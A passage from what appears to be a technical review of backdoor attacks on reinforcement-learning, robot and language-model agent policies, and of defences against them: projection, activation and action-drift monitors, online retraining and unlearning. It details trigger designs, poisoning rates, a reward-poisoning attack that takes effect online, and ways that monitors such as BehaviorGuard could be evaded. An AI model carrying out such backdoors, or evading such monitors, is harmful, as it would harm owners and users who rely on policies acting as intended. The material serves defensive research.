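Bharti and colleagues tested the method on two Atari games with backdoored agents that had learned online. In Boxing, the state was 32 bytes of the game's memory, and the trigger set an unused byte to 255. That byte was always zero in clean play, which is the ideal case for the defence. In Breakout, the trigger was a white 6 × 6 pixel square in the corner of the screen. With enough clean samples, up to 24 in Boxing and tens of thousands in Breakout, the protected agents scored about as well with the trigger as without it. Keeping too few directions removed information that the agent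 needed, while keeping too many let the trigger through.

Gong and colleagues later tried the method on eight of their nine types of offline-trained agent, with the trigger present for one step in every 20. The table shows some of the gains and failures.

| Agent | Return without the trigger | With the trigger | With the trigger and projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, behaviour cloning | 3,544 | 911 | 1,502 |
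| Hopper, IQL | 3,570 | 2,691 | 2,655 |
| Half-Cheetah, BEAR | 4,100 | 3,090 | 4,021 |
| Half-Cheetah, behaviour cloning | 4,174 | 3,168 | 2,964 |
| Walker2D, IQL | 1,629 | 1,111 | 1,302 |
| Walker2D, CQL | 3,507 | 2,953 | 2,890 |
| Carla-Lane, behaviour cloning | 400 | 365 | 401 |
| Carla-Lane, BCQ | 221 | 154 | 153 |

Returns rose for 25 of the 32 agents, but often by very little. Across the eight agents for each task, projection recovered 16% of the total return lost to the trigger on Hopper, 21% on Half-Cheetah, 12% on Walker2D and 60% on Carla-Lane. More than half of the Half-Cheetah gain came from BEAR.

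The better result on the driving task fits the theory. A white patch in the corner of a road image probably lies mostly in directions where clean images vary little. The robot triggers change velocity readings, which vary widely as the robot runs, so the projection can't remove them without also removing information the policy needs. These results don't include the more damaging 20-step trigger or the effect of projection on the agents' clean returns.

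Uddin, Lotfi and colleagues (2026), in *ORAN-DEFEND*, measured how recovery depends on the trigger's direction. Their policies control a mobile phone network, based on 160 readings of signal quality and traffic. For each trigger, they computed

η = length of the trigger's part in the discarded directions / length of the whole trigger

In the two-dimensional example, η is 1 when the trigger adds (2, −2), 0 when it sets both readings to 1.5, and 0.71 when it overwrites one reading. In the network, projection restored all of the lost return when η was 0.985, 22% when it was 0.67, and almost none when it was 0.45 or 0.36. A trigger that lies mostly outside the safe subspace can therefore still work after projection.

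An autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation and rebuilds it, can learn curved patterns that a flat subspace misses. Trained only on clean data, it restored at least 94.7% of the return in all four cases. However, the test was too easy because the policy had only two actions, one of which was always harmful, so a defence could destroy most of the information in the observation and still score perfectly. Projection kept a perfect score even when a version of the test used only eight clean states, which can span at most eight of the 160 dimensions. A robot that has to balance would be a much better test for the autoencoder.

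### Triggers that belong in the scene

Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, repeated the Breakout test with two triggers. Projection again removed a white square, but it failed against an in-distribution trigger, a tile missing from the wall that the player breaks down. With that trigger, the agent's score didn't improve, and changing the number of directions hardly helped.

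The game's rules made that particular gap practically impossible, but tiles disappear throughout ordinary play. The safe subspace presumably has to include the directions that represent missing tiles, because the agent needs them to see the wall.

*PNAct* (2025) provides another example, in which simulated robots must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The trigger is the positions of vases that are already in the scene as obstacles, so a filter that removed those positions would also hide obstacles from the robot.

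The standard test environment for such triggers is LavaWorld, which Ashcraft and Karra published in 2021. The agent crosses a small grid to a goal, passing through a gap in a river of lava. Each episode also contains three extra lava squares in a row, which rarely line up with the river to form a cross. When they do, the backdoored agent walks into the lava.

The US research agency IARPA and the standards agency NIST built a detection challenge, TrojAI, around a similar lava grid and supplied 300 models for training and testing detectors. Vyas and colleagues point out that few owners have the resources to train so many models. An owner with one suspect policy also has no labelled examples to show what backdoored policies look like.

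### Checking the neurons at run time

Vyas and colleagues therefore built a detector that needs only the suspect policy and clean episodes. Unlike activation clustering of training data, it checks the network while the agent is acting:

1. The owner runs 10,000 LavaWorld episodes without triggers and records the activations of 64 neurons.
2. For each neuron, they set a normal range, such as the 2nd to the 98th percentile of its clean activations.
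3. During use, they count the activations outside these ranges and flag the episode if the count exceeds a threshold.

With those percentiles, each neuron is outside its range 4% of the time even on clean data, so the threshold has to allow for two or three of the 64 being outside at a typical step.

The best version flagged 92% of the triggered episodes and 3% of the clean ones, a good result for such a simple detector against a trigger made entirely of ordinary squares. But Vyas and colleagues chose that version by testing nine pairs of percentiles and 80 thresholds on triggered episodes. A real defender has only clean episodes, which they could use to set the false-alarm rate but not to measure how many triggers the detector misses.

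If one episode in 1,000 contains the trigger, about 97% of the alarms will be false. The detector also classifies whole episodes, so it isn't clear whether the alarm would come before the agent reached the lava.

The agent learned online with PPO, and nobody seems to have tested these ranges on an offline-trained policy. An attacker who controls training might also evade them, since Tan and Shokri trained a classifier to represent clean and poisoned inputs almost identically.

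### Overriding unusual actions

*BehaviorGuard* monitors the policy's outputs instead. In clean runs, the owner measures the mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ of the probability that the policy assigns to each action k. At each later step t, the drift score is

driftₜ = ½ Σₖ ((pₜ,ₖ − μₖ) / σₖ)²

where pₜ,ₖ is the current probability of action k. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to σₖ to avoid dividing by zero.) Suppose a policy has three actions with mean probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a trigger changes them to 0.02, 0.03 and 0.95, the drift score is about 43. A step on which every probability is one standard deviation from its mean scores 1.5.

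To judge a whole run, the method combines the average drift score with a tail statistic, which is the share of steps with rare drift scores. A score is rare if its estimated density is below the 5th percentile for clean runs. The method rescales the average and the tail statistic by their usual variation in clean runs, adds them, and divides the total by √2. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds the 95th percentile for clean runs, so about one clean run in 20 should cause a false alarm even if conditions haven't changed.

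If the drift score stays above its own 95th percentile for five consecutive steps, the guard replaces the policy's action with a reference action half of the time. The reference action for step t is the most common action at step t in clean runs. If the run outlasts the reference sequence, the sequence restarts.

The table gives average scores over 1,000 rounds, including a test of the projection method by the same group.

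| Game | No trigger: undefended | No trigger: projection | No trigger: *BehaviorGuard* | Trigger: undefended | Trigger: projection | Trigger: *BehaviorGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 212 | 465 | 33 | 221 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 282 | 775 | 114 | 429 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 902 | 1,673 | 141 | 825 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | not reported | 18.5 | 2.1 | not reported | 18.2 |

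Projection roughly halved the clean scores here, whereas Bharti and colleagues had recovered the full clean score in Breakout, possibly because the two groups kept different numbers of directions. Projection was also slow on images. Running 1,000 episodes took about 77 minutes, compared with about 14 without a defence and 16 with *BehaviorGuard*. Speed would not be a problem for Half-Cheetah, where projecting 17 readings takes 289 multiplications.

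*BehaviorGuard* reports surprisingly good results, given that the guard leaves half of the flagged actions in place and its replacements ignore where the ball or the enemies are. With the guard, the triggered Breakout agent scored 518, compared with 445 when there was no trigger or defence. The paper attributes such gains to a regularising effect. Alternatively, these games may unfold so similarly each time that a memorised sequence of good moves works well. An independent test with more varied starting conditions would be valuable.

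Time-indexed actions look unsuitable for most robots. A walking robot that starts half a stride late would receive torques meant for the other leg. A delivery robot would turn at the usual time even if a person had delayed it. A safer reference would choose actions based on the state, for example by finding the most similar trusted record and using its action. This is close to being a simple policy itself, and the owner would have to check that the trigger didn't distort the search for similar states.

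The drift score has a related weakness, because it compares each probability with an average over all states. Suppose a policy is certain to steer left in half of its states and right in the other half. Each probability then has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the drift score is 1 at every step. Steering left at the wrong moment also scores 1, so the guard would not detect it.

Gong and colleagues' attack would also benefit from the five-step wait. A trigger that lasts one step in every 20 couldn't activate the guard unless the robot stayed disturbed for several steps afterwards. During a 20-step trigger, the guard could act from the fifth step and would replace about eight actions, leaving about twelve bad ones. The experiments didn't include this attack or any offline-trained agent. They included two-player contests with continuous actions, but the paper lists extending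 the override to continuous-action policies as future work. A policy that outputs one exact torque has no action probabilities from which to compute a drift score. The paper also leaves testing against attackers who deliberately keep the drift small to future work.

### Monitoring vision-language-action policies

*TMT*, from October 2026, monitors the internal features of policies that turn images and instructions into robot movements. The detector has two parts, both trained on runs without triggers:

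- The token part learns what the features entering the policy's main network normally look like, given the features from the previous query. A query is one call to the policy, which returns a short series of actions.
- The transition part learns to predict how the features change from one layer to the next. A large prediction error suggests that the network is processing the input in an unusual way.

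Either part can raise the alarm. The detector needs access to the policy's internal features but no examples of triggers.

The main experiment used OpenVLA-OFT policies with three different backdoors. BadVLA makes the robot fail its task, GoBA makes it handle an object chosen by the attacker, and DropVLA makes it open its gripper too early. The detector was trained on three of ten long LIBERO tasks and tested on the other seven. For comparison, a second version of the detector was trained on clean runs from all ten tasks.

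| Backdoor | Familiar tasks: triggered runs detected | Familiar tasks: false alarms | New tasks: triggered runs detected | New tasks: false alarms | New tasks: average delay in queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 100% | 1.6% | 100% | 0.6% | 0 |
| GoBA | 95.4% | 0.6% | 83.4% | 8.6% | 0.3 |
| DropVLA | 100% | 1.3% | 73.6% | 0% | 5.7 |

No other method performed nearly as well on new tasks with GoBA or DropVLA. The next-best detection rate for GoBA was 42.9%, from a method that also flagged 42.9% of clean runs, which is no better than guessing. GoBA is hard to detect because the robot still moves sensibly but handles the wrong object. TrustVLA, the monitor by Fu and colleagues, detected every BadVLA run but only 18% of GoBA runs, with false alarms on about half of the clean runs.

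The delays are averages over detected runs only. A delay of 5.7 queries may be too long for DropVLA, because a robot that opens its gripper early will probably have dropped the object before the alarm.

The good results on new tasks also depend on the detector having already caught an attack on a familiar task. The transition part monitors only one pair of neighbouring layers, and the owner can't choose that pair until the token part has caught a triggered run on a familiar task. On new tasks, the token part by itself detected only 0.6% of GoBA runs and 15.2% of DropVLA runs, so an owner whose first attack came on a new task would probably miss it. The paper also describes the whole comparison as post hoc, so a test with settings fixed in advance would be more convincing.

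On a real arm with a GoBA backdoor, the detector caught every triggered run on two new tasks and raised no false alarms. A much simpler method that checks the robot's joint states did equally well, so this test may have been easy. Each task had 30 runs, and even if all 60 had been clean, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 5%.

An owner who can retrain the policy after all could use the same paper's purifier, which trains the policy to ignore a known trigger. The purifier needs matching images with and without the trigger. To produce them, a frozen copy of the policy chooses actions from the clean images, and the simulator carries out the same actions in a second scene that contains the trigger. The paper reports high success rates for the purifier on the benchmark's original tasks, but its results on new tasks cover only the detector.

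The two parts of the paper could work together. After an alarm, the owner could look through the recording for an unfamiliar object, then use it as the trigger for the purifier. This should work for a visible object such as GoBA's box, but would be harder if the trigger were an unusual arrangement of familiar things.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What the owner needs | False alarms | Delay | Tested on policies trained from recordings? |
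|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection (Bharti and colleagues) | Clean states; no access to the weights | None, but it alters every observation | None | Yes, on *BAFFLE*'s agents, with mixed results |
| Neuron ranges (Vyas and colleagues) | Clean episodes and the policy's activations | 3% of episodes | Not measured | No |
| *BehaviorGuard* | Clean runs, action probabilities and reference actions | About 5% of runs, by design | At least five steps before an override | No |
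| *TMT* | Clean runs, internal features and one earlier incident | 0% to 8.6% of runs on new tasks | 0 to 5.7 queries on average | Yes, on vision-language-action policies |

All four methods depend on clean data, which is hard to collect without a simulator. Trusted recordings could replace live runs for projection and the neuron ranges, since the owner can feed recorded observations through the policy and store its activations. But the policy may reach states that the recordings don't include, and each of those could cause a false alarm.

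The downloaded training set is a bad source of clean data because it may contain the trigger. When Uddin and colleagues mixed 10% triggered data into the calibration set, recovery from one attack fell from 99.9% to zero because the safe subspace then included the trigger. The neuron ranges would have a similar problem with a dataset like *BAFFLE*'s, in which 10% of the records are triggered. If a neuron responds strongly only to the trigger, the 98th percentile of its activations would come from a triggered record, so the detector would treat the trigger as normal.

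*BehaviorGuard* reports that backdoored policies behave slightly differently from unpoisoned ones even when the trigger is absent. To detect that difference, the owner would need clean runs from an unpoisoned policy, but the paper assumes the owner has only the suspect one. If the owner calibrates on the suspect policy's clean runs, its unusual behavior becomes part of the baseline, and the method can detect only the larger change when the trigger appears.

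For a policy that takes a few sensor readings as input, it is reasonable to start with the neuron ranges and a filter on the joint distribution of the readings, because both need few resources and can use the same trusted recordings. Projection is worth trying on camera images, where an artificial patch may lie outside the safe subspace, but the owner should first check how much projection lowers the clean return.

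The owner also needs a safe response to an alarm. Vyas and colleagues suggest handing control to a person, which suits a slow vehicle better than a fast one. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but a running robot that loses its policy will fall. Its owner would need a simple, trusted controller that can bring the robot to a halt, and would have to test that controller from the awkward positions a triggered policy might leave the robot in.

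## Does a backdoor survive further training by online reinforcement learning?

In published tests on language-model agents and game agents, backdoors mostly survived online reinforcement learning if the trigger was absent during that training. Nobody seems to have published such a test on a policy trained by offline reinforcement learning or on a vision-language-action policy.

Online training has a clear advantage over clean fine-tuning because the agent chooses its own actions and receives true rewards for them. If it takes the bad action, a low reward can discourage it from doing so again. This helps only if something activates the backdoor during training.

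### What the online phase inherits

Yu, Kang and Zhang (2024), in *Offline Reward Perturbation Boosts Distributional Shift in Online RL*, studied poisoning of offline-to-online training. Their victim follows a common procedure, CQL followed by SAC:

1. The owner trains an actor (the policy) and a critic on the offline dataset with CQL.
2. SAC starts from both trained networks but drops CQL's penalty on unrecorded actions.
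3. The agent acts in the environment and adds each new transition to a store that already holds the offline dataset.
4. SAC draws a batch from the store. It moves the critic's estimate for each recorded action towards the recorded reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It also moves the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly. Then it returns to step 3.

Poison can enter the online phase through the hidden rule in the actor, the inflated value estimates in the critic that led to it, and the forged records in the stored data. New experience adds true rewards, but only for the states the agent visits.

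### Estimates that online training never corrects

Suppose a robot takes a single step, forwards or backwards, and then the episode ends. A forward step earns a reward of 5 and a backward step earns −3, with or without the trigger. The critic is a table of values, and each experience moves one entry a tenth of the way towards the reward received.

| State | Action | True reward | After offline training | After 1,000 online steps without the trigger | After 8 more steps with it |
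|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Forwards | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Normal | Backwards | −3 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Triggered | Forwards | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Triggered | Backwards | −3 | 6 | 6 | 0.9 |

After offline training, the forged rewards have raised the estimate for stepping backwards with the trigger to 6. The estimate for stepping forwards with the trigger is only 1, because nobody recorded that action and CQL pushed its estimate down. Online, the robot steps forwards 900 times and backwards 100 times to explore, all without the trigger, so both normal estimates reach their true values. The triggered estimates don't change, and more steps without the trigger wouldn't change them.

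If the trigger then appears during training, the robot steps backwards and earns −3. After n such steps, its estimate for stepping backwards is −3 + 9 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 1 on the eighth step. The robot then tries stepping forwards and learns that this earns 5. The backdoor would have lasted indefinitely if the trigger had never appeared in training, but here it disappears after eight backward steps.

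### How a neural network differs from a table

A network uses the same weights for many states, so training on normal states also changes its estimates for triggered ones. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of side effect in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. They continued training agents online on a simulated kitchen task, with 25%, 10%, 5% or none of each batch coming from the offline dataset. The less offline data they used, the more the critic's estimates for that dataset diverged, even though its errors on new experience stayed small.

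Their data contained no poison, but a critic's estimates for triggered states could drift in the same way, because poisoned records are also part of an offline dataset. Drift wouldn't necessarily remove the backdoor, because the actor learns from the difference between the estimates for each action. If both triggered estimates in the table fell by 4, to 2 and −3, stepping backwards would still have the higher estimate.

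Forgetting can also destroy useful behavior. Without offline data, CQL and IQL agents fell to nearly zero success on the kitchen task and didn't recover. Forgetting on that scale might well erase a backdoor, but the owner would also lose the policy they wanted to improve.

The actor is a separate network, and it may keep the rule after the critic has lost the forged values. SAC trains the actor only on states from the batch. If none of those states contains the trigger, the parts of the actor that respond only to it receive no gradient, as in clean fine-tuning.

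### Recipes that replay the poison

Suppose each batch has 256 records, half of them from an offline dataset with a 10% poisoning rate. A batch then contains 12.8 poisoned records on average, and only about one batch in 720,000 contains none. Over 100,000 training steps, the networks are trained on poisoned records about 1.28 million times.

Keeping offline and online records in a single buffer, as in CQL followed by SAC, is worse at first. With a million offline records, an early batch contains about 26 poisoned ones. The number falls to 13 only after the agent has collected a million records of its own.

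Several newer methods change what carries over from offline to online training. Zhou, Peng and colleagues propose WSRL, which discards the offline dataset. The trained policy first fills a new replay buffer by acting for 5,000 steps without learning, and then online training begins. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Online Pre-Training for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, add a new critic. Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, test replacing the offline-trained critic.

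| Recipe | Offline data | Critic | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL followed by SAC | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Shin and colleagues | Kept | Old one kept, new one added | Kept |
| WSRL | Discarded | Kept | Kept |
| Dong and colleagues | Kept | Replaced | Kept, with small corrections |

On six robot-manipulation tasks, Dong and colleagues found that a critic with random initial weights did about as well as a pretrained one, and sometimes better, so an owner who distrusts the pretrained critic can discard it with little loss of performance. But their store of training data starts with the offline dataset, so a new critic would also learn the forged rewards unless the owner discarded or cleaned that dataset.

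The pretrained policy would remain in the method of Dong and colleagues, who train a second, smaller policy that can change each of the pretrained policy's actions only by a limited amount. If the limit is 0.1 and the backdoor outputs a torque of −0.8 where 0.7 would be correct, the second policy can raise the torque only to −0.7. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, keep a frozen copy of the offline policy beside the new one. Their method is meant to cope with corrupted data, not triggers, and online training can't remove a backdoor from the frozen copy.

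Replaying forged records doesn't guarantee that the backdoor survives. In *CS-GBA*, a poisoned record combines the bad action with the next state that the original action produced. The bad action's estimated value is therefore the forged reward plus the value of a good next state, which may be only slightly more than the original action's value. During offline training, CQL's penalty also lowers the estimated value of the good action in the triggered state. Once training switches to SAC, which has no such penalty, that estimate may rise because the network generalises from normal states, and it could exceed the bad action's. An algorithm that keeps copying recorded actions, as IQL does, would probably preserve the backdoor better, but no published experiment seems to have compared the two.

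### A poison that takes effect when online training starts

In Yu and colleagues' own attack, which changes only rewards, a poisoned critic can do harm online without any trigger. Suppose a good action is truly worth 8, and an action missing from the offline data is worth 2. A clean critic estimates them at 8 and 1. The attacker alters rewards so that both estimates rise by 8, to 16 and 9. The policy still prefers the good action, so it performs normally after offline training. Online, true rewards bring the estimate for the good action back down to 8. The other action now looks better at 9, so the agent switches to it.

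An attacker can't edit the critic directly, so they train a substitute CQL agent and repeatedly adjust the rewards to raise its value estimates for random actions. A second term in the objective keeps the conservative penalty low, so that performance after offline training stays normal. The attacker needs no access to the victim's networks or the online environment.

The conference draft, *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, gives results for four environments, averaged over five runs. In Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D, the attack altered 2% of the transitions, and could change the altered rewards by up to 4 on average. Ordinary rewards in Hopper range from 0 to 6. In Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent must reach a goal without falling into a hole, the attacker could alter every transition, by 0.1 on average.

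In all four environments, the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones after offline training. The return then fell from 0.65 to 0.3 in Frozen Lake, from about 3,000 to 2,600 in Hopper (a modest 13% drop) and from 3,800 to 2,500 in Walker2D, well below the unpoisoned agents' range of 3,200 to 4,000. The draft also reports a drop in Half-Cheetah, but only as a graph. Raising every candidate reward by the same amount did almost no harm in the three robot tasks, which suggests that the choice of changes mattered more than their size.

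This attack isn't a triggered backdoor, because no pattern in the observation activates it and the attacker can't choose when the policy fails. An owner who watches the return during online training would see it drop and could go back to the saved offline policy, which still works.

Yu and colleagues expect the victim to recover eventually, given unlimited online training. This makes sense for their attack, because the mistake leads the agent to try the overrated action. In the example, the agent earns 2 from that action and lowers its estimate until the good action looks best again. Their expectation doesn't carry over to a triggered backdoor, because a critic's mistake about triggered states doesn't lead the agent to any of those states. However long the agent trains, it won't be led to discover the error.

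### When the trigger appears during training

Exploration rarely produces a trigger, because it only varies the robot's actions, and no sequence of torques will put a white patch in a camera image or a blue mug on a table. But if the trigger is made of ordinary joint velocities, the robot may come close to those values by chance. If one state in 1,000 is close enough to activate the rule, 100,000 online steps would include about 100 activations, each followed by a true reward. As with clean fine-tuning, though, the rule may be too narrow for the robot to activate it this often by chance.

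Tests on game agents suggest that regular exposure to the real trigger during retraining helps counter a backdoor, but is not always enough. In the *SHINE* experiments, retraining in the attacker's presence without using the recovered trigger restored most of the lost score in Space Invaders, but less than a third of the lost win rate in You-Shall-Not-Pass.

An attacker who controls the trigger can wait until training ends to use it. The owner could respond by altering the observations during training with guesses at the trigger, such as unfamiliar objects or sensor readings set to their medians. Online training makes this easier because the agent can find the correct action for each altered observation by trial and error, so the owner doesn't have to supply it. This works only if the reward reflects the harm the backdoor causes.

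### Direct tests of survival

Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test in *Malice in Agentland*, using a language-model agent that handles retail requests by calling software tools. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to imitate recorded interactions, 5% of them poisoned, so that a trigger made it leak private information to an attacker. They then continued training with GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), an online method that has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. This stage used 200 clean tasks, no triggers, and a reward for completing the task.

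Zhan and colleagues ran a similar test on their coding agents, applying 150 steps of GRPO after clean fine-tuning had weakened the backdoors. In the table, "strengthened" marks a backdoor they had optimised to persist.

| Agent | Attack success before online training | Attack success after | Task success before | Task success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, 7 billion parameters | 99.7% | 99.6% | 35.4% | 45.3% |
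| Coding, 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Coding, 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
| Coding, 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Coding, 7 billion, strengthened | 74% | 76% | 7.7% | 9.0% |

The retail result is more convincing because task success rose by about ten percentage points, which shows that online training changed the agent. The backdoor nevertheless stayed as strong as before. Boisvert and colleagues explain that a reward for task completion doesn't penalize an agent that leaks the data and still finishes the task. Since the trigger never appeared in training, a better reward wouldn't have helped on its own.

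The coding agents improved so little that their results are weaker evidence of what longer online training would do. The 7-billion-parameter agent went from solving 20 of 300 tasks to solving 27, which could be chance. Zhan and colleagues also report that online training sometimes strengthened a backdoor. When the trigger came at the first possible point in the interaction, attack success rose from 6% to 12% for the 30-billion-parameter agent and from 34% to 42% for the strengthened 7-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from 100 triggered prompts, so neither increase is much more than one and a half standard errors. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether the increases would recur.

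GRPO might struggle to remove a strong backdoor even if the trigger did appear. If the agent takes the bad action in 99% of attempts, and each group contains eight attempts, all eight will be bad in about 92% of groups (0.99⁸). If those attempts all earn the same low reward, none is better than the group's average, so their rewards don't change the policy. SAC's critic would lower its estimate for the bad action after each low reward, without comparing attempts within a group.

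Tests on game agents come closer to robot control. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) planted a backdoor using an opponent that plays a series of trigger moves, then starts losing on purpose if the victim responds with the attacker's chosen actions. After the victim trained for 64,000 more steps against normal players, the trigger's success rate had fallen by only 5%, and the trigger still reduced the victim's performance by more than 80%. But 64,000 steps is a short run compared with the 300,000 that Shin and colleagues allow for online training. All nine backdoors in *BIRD* also survived fine-tuning in a clean environment. Most of these game agents had originally learned online, so their critics hadn't had to switch from conservative to ordinary training, as an offline-trained agent's critic would.

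No one seems to have tested whether backdoors in vision-language-action policies survive online reinforcement learning. The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) includes reinforcement-learning methods among the ways to make robot policies more robust, but lists them separately from defences against backdoors. Huang and colleagues tested their attack only against supervised fine-tuning and image filtering, and Zhou, Wei and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning to test INFUSE. The INFUSE backdoor sits in modules that supervised fine-tuning hardly changes. It is unknown whether reinforcement learning changes those modules more, and a training recipe that freezes them would leave the backdoor's weights unchanged.

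### How to test offline-trained policies

An experiment could use the poisoned Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Walker2D datasets from *BAFFLE* and *CS-GBA*:

1. Train CQL, IQL and TD3+BC agents on clean and poisoned data, with at least five random seeds for each.
2. Continue training online for 300,000 steps. Keep or reset the actor, keep or reset the critic, and keep or discard the offline data, in all eight combinations.
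3. Repeat each run with the trigger absent, present in one step out of 10,000, and present in one out of 100. The agent would then meet it 0, about 30 or about 3,000 times.
4. At regular intervals, pause training and measure the return without the trigger, with a 20-step burst, and with the trigger at every tenth step, the two patterns that Zhao and colleagues use. Also compare the actor's actions in the same states with and without the trigger.

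Resetting the actor, the critic and the data together amounts to training from scratch, which gives a baseline. Resetting them in other combinations would show which inherited part preserves the backdoor. If the backdoor survives without the offline data and the old critic, the actor must be preserving it. If it returns after the owner resets both networks, the policy must be relearning it from the offline data.

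Online training also changes the clean return, so a smaller relative loss doesn't necessarily mean the backdoor has weakened. Suppose the clean return rises from 3,000 to 6,000 and the triggered return rises from 1,500 to 4,500. The trigger still lowers the return by 1,500, but the relative loss halves from 50% to 25%, which could be mistaken for a partial repair. Wang and colleagues report both the relative and the absolute loss for this reason. Clean agents also need the same online training and triggered tests, since a policy that has practised recovering from falls may cope better with any disturbance, whether or not it still contains the backdoor.

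## Can deleting data after training undo a backdoor?

Deleting the poisoned records and training a new policy on the rest removes a backdoor if the owner has found nearly all of them. Editing the existing policy is much faster but less reliable, and nobody seems to have tested it as a repair for a triggered backdoor in an offline-trained policy. Deletion can also do harm, because some backdoors take effect only after the owner deletes particular records.

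Machine unlearning removes the influence of chosen training data from a finished model. Much of the research responds to privacy laws, such as the European Union's GDPR, that let people have their data erased. Exact unlearning retrains the model from scratch without the deleted records. SISA, a 2021 method, reduces the retraining by splitting the dataset into parts and training a separate model on each, so the owner retrains only the models whose parts contained deleted records. If every part contains poisoned data, the owner must still retrain every model. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model so that it resembles a retrained one.

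### Poison that the owner hasn't found

Both kinds of unlearning need a list of records to delete. A privacy request comes with one, but an owner who suspects poisoning first has to find the poisoned trajectories, and the available filters are largely untested on backdoors.

Deleting only some of the poisoned data may not weaken a backdoor at all. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) put a trigger and a false label on 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. When they deleted fewer than 80% of the poisoned images and retrained, the backdoor didn't weaken. A little over 100 remaining poisoned images, about 0.2% of the dataset, were therefore enough to restore it.

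Nobody seems to have measured this threshold for a policy. If an owner found and deleted 80% of the poisoned records in a dataset with a 10% poisoning rate, the rest would make up 2.2% of the remaining data. That is close to the 2.31% that was enough for the red-patch attack on behaviour cloning.

Selective synaptic dampening (SSD), an approximate method, did better than retraining in the CIFAR-10 test. It measures how much each weight matters for the identified poison relative to the other data, then shrinks the weights with the highest ratios. SSD removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but clean accuracy fell by about nine percentage points. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) modified SSD and reduced its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Both versions, like pruning, rely on the backdoor being concentrated in a few weights,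 and pruning has done badly on robot policies and world models.

The owner must also decide whether to delete whole trajectories or single transitions. *BAFFLE* spreads its poison over nearly every trajectory, so deleting those trajectories would leave almost no data. Deleting single transitions is feasible for algorithms such as CQL and TD3+BC, which can learn from one transition at a time.

### TrajDeleter

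Gong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *TrajDeleter*, present an approximate method for offline reinforcement learning. They count a trajectory as forgotten if the agent performs worse in that trajectory's states. The method starts from the trained policy and critic and has two stages:

1. Forgetting, for 8,000 steps. The policy π is trained to maximise E_remaining[Q(s, π(s))] − λ E_deleted[Q(s, π(s))], where the two averages run over states from the remaining and the deleted trajectories, and λ is 1. The policy moves towards actions that the critic rates highly in the remaining states and poorly in the deleted ones. The critic keeps learning from both sets.
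2. Convergence training, for 2,000 steps on the remaining trajectories only. This minimises ‖Q_new(s, a) − Q_original(s, a)‖, which brings the critic's estimates back towards their original values, and the policy continues to learn from the critic. Without this stage, returns on Hopper were about 1,300 points lower on average.

The whole procedure took between three and four minutes per task, whereas retraining took more than three hours.

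Gong, Li and colleagues tested TrajDeleter against poisoning by replacing the recorded actions in some trajectories with 1.5 times their mean value. They trained agents on the altered data and then used TrajDeleter to delete the altered trajectories. The table shows average returns for a poisoning rate of 5%.

| Task | Retrained on clean data | Poisoned | After TrajDeleter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,357 | 2,059 | 3,421 |
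| Half-Cheetah | 5,761 | 5,455 | 5,679 |
| Walker2D | 3,868 | 3,158 | 3,855 |

Poisoning reduced the returns by an average of 37.0%, 7.0% and 18.8% across this test and another at 1%. After deletion, the average returns were within 2% of those from retraining on clean data.

This poison was general corruption without a trigger, and it hurt the agents' performance all the time. The remaining data showed the correct actions for the same ordinary states, so a little more training on them might have repaired the agents without forgetting, but the test didn't include plain fine-tuning for comparison. With a triggered backdoor, the remaining data would contain no triggered states.

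TrajDeleter's method of forgetting may also be unsuitable for removing a backdoor. The owner wants the policy to act normally when the trigger appears, but the forgetting stage teaches it to choose actions with low estimated value in the deleted states, which would be the states containing the trigger. If the critic's estimate for the attacker's action is too high, the policy will move away from that action, but possibly towards another bad one.

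The paper's own check for forgetting, TrajAuditor, couldn't settle this. It compares the critic's estimates along a deleted trajectory with those of agents known to have trained on it. The forgetting stage directly lowers these estimates, so an agent could pass the check without behaving like a retrained one. For policies this small, an owner who knows which records are poisoned should take the three hours to retrain.

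### Approximate unlearning in larger models

Retraining takes much more compute for large models, but approximate methods for avoiding it have performed poorly there too. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight such methods on an image classifier and a small language model. They gave each method the full list of poisoned samples and up to 10% of the original training compute. No method matched retraining across the different kinds of poison.

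Fine-tuning the classifier on the remaining data worked fairly well against general corruption. With 2.5% of the images poisoned, it raised accuracy from 69.6% to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. But it typically failed against attacks aimed at particular inputs. This is another reason not to treat the TrajDeleter result as evidence about backdoors. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poison moves the weights in directions that clean gradients don't affect, much like the trigger weight v in the linear policy. If so, an unlearning method would have to train on the poisoned samples. TrajDeleter does this, so it may have an advantage over clean fine-tuning.

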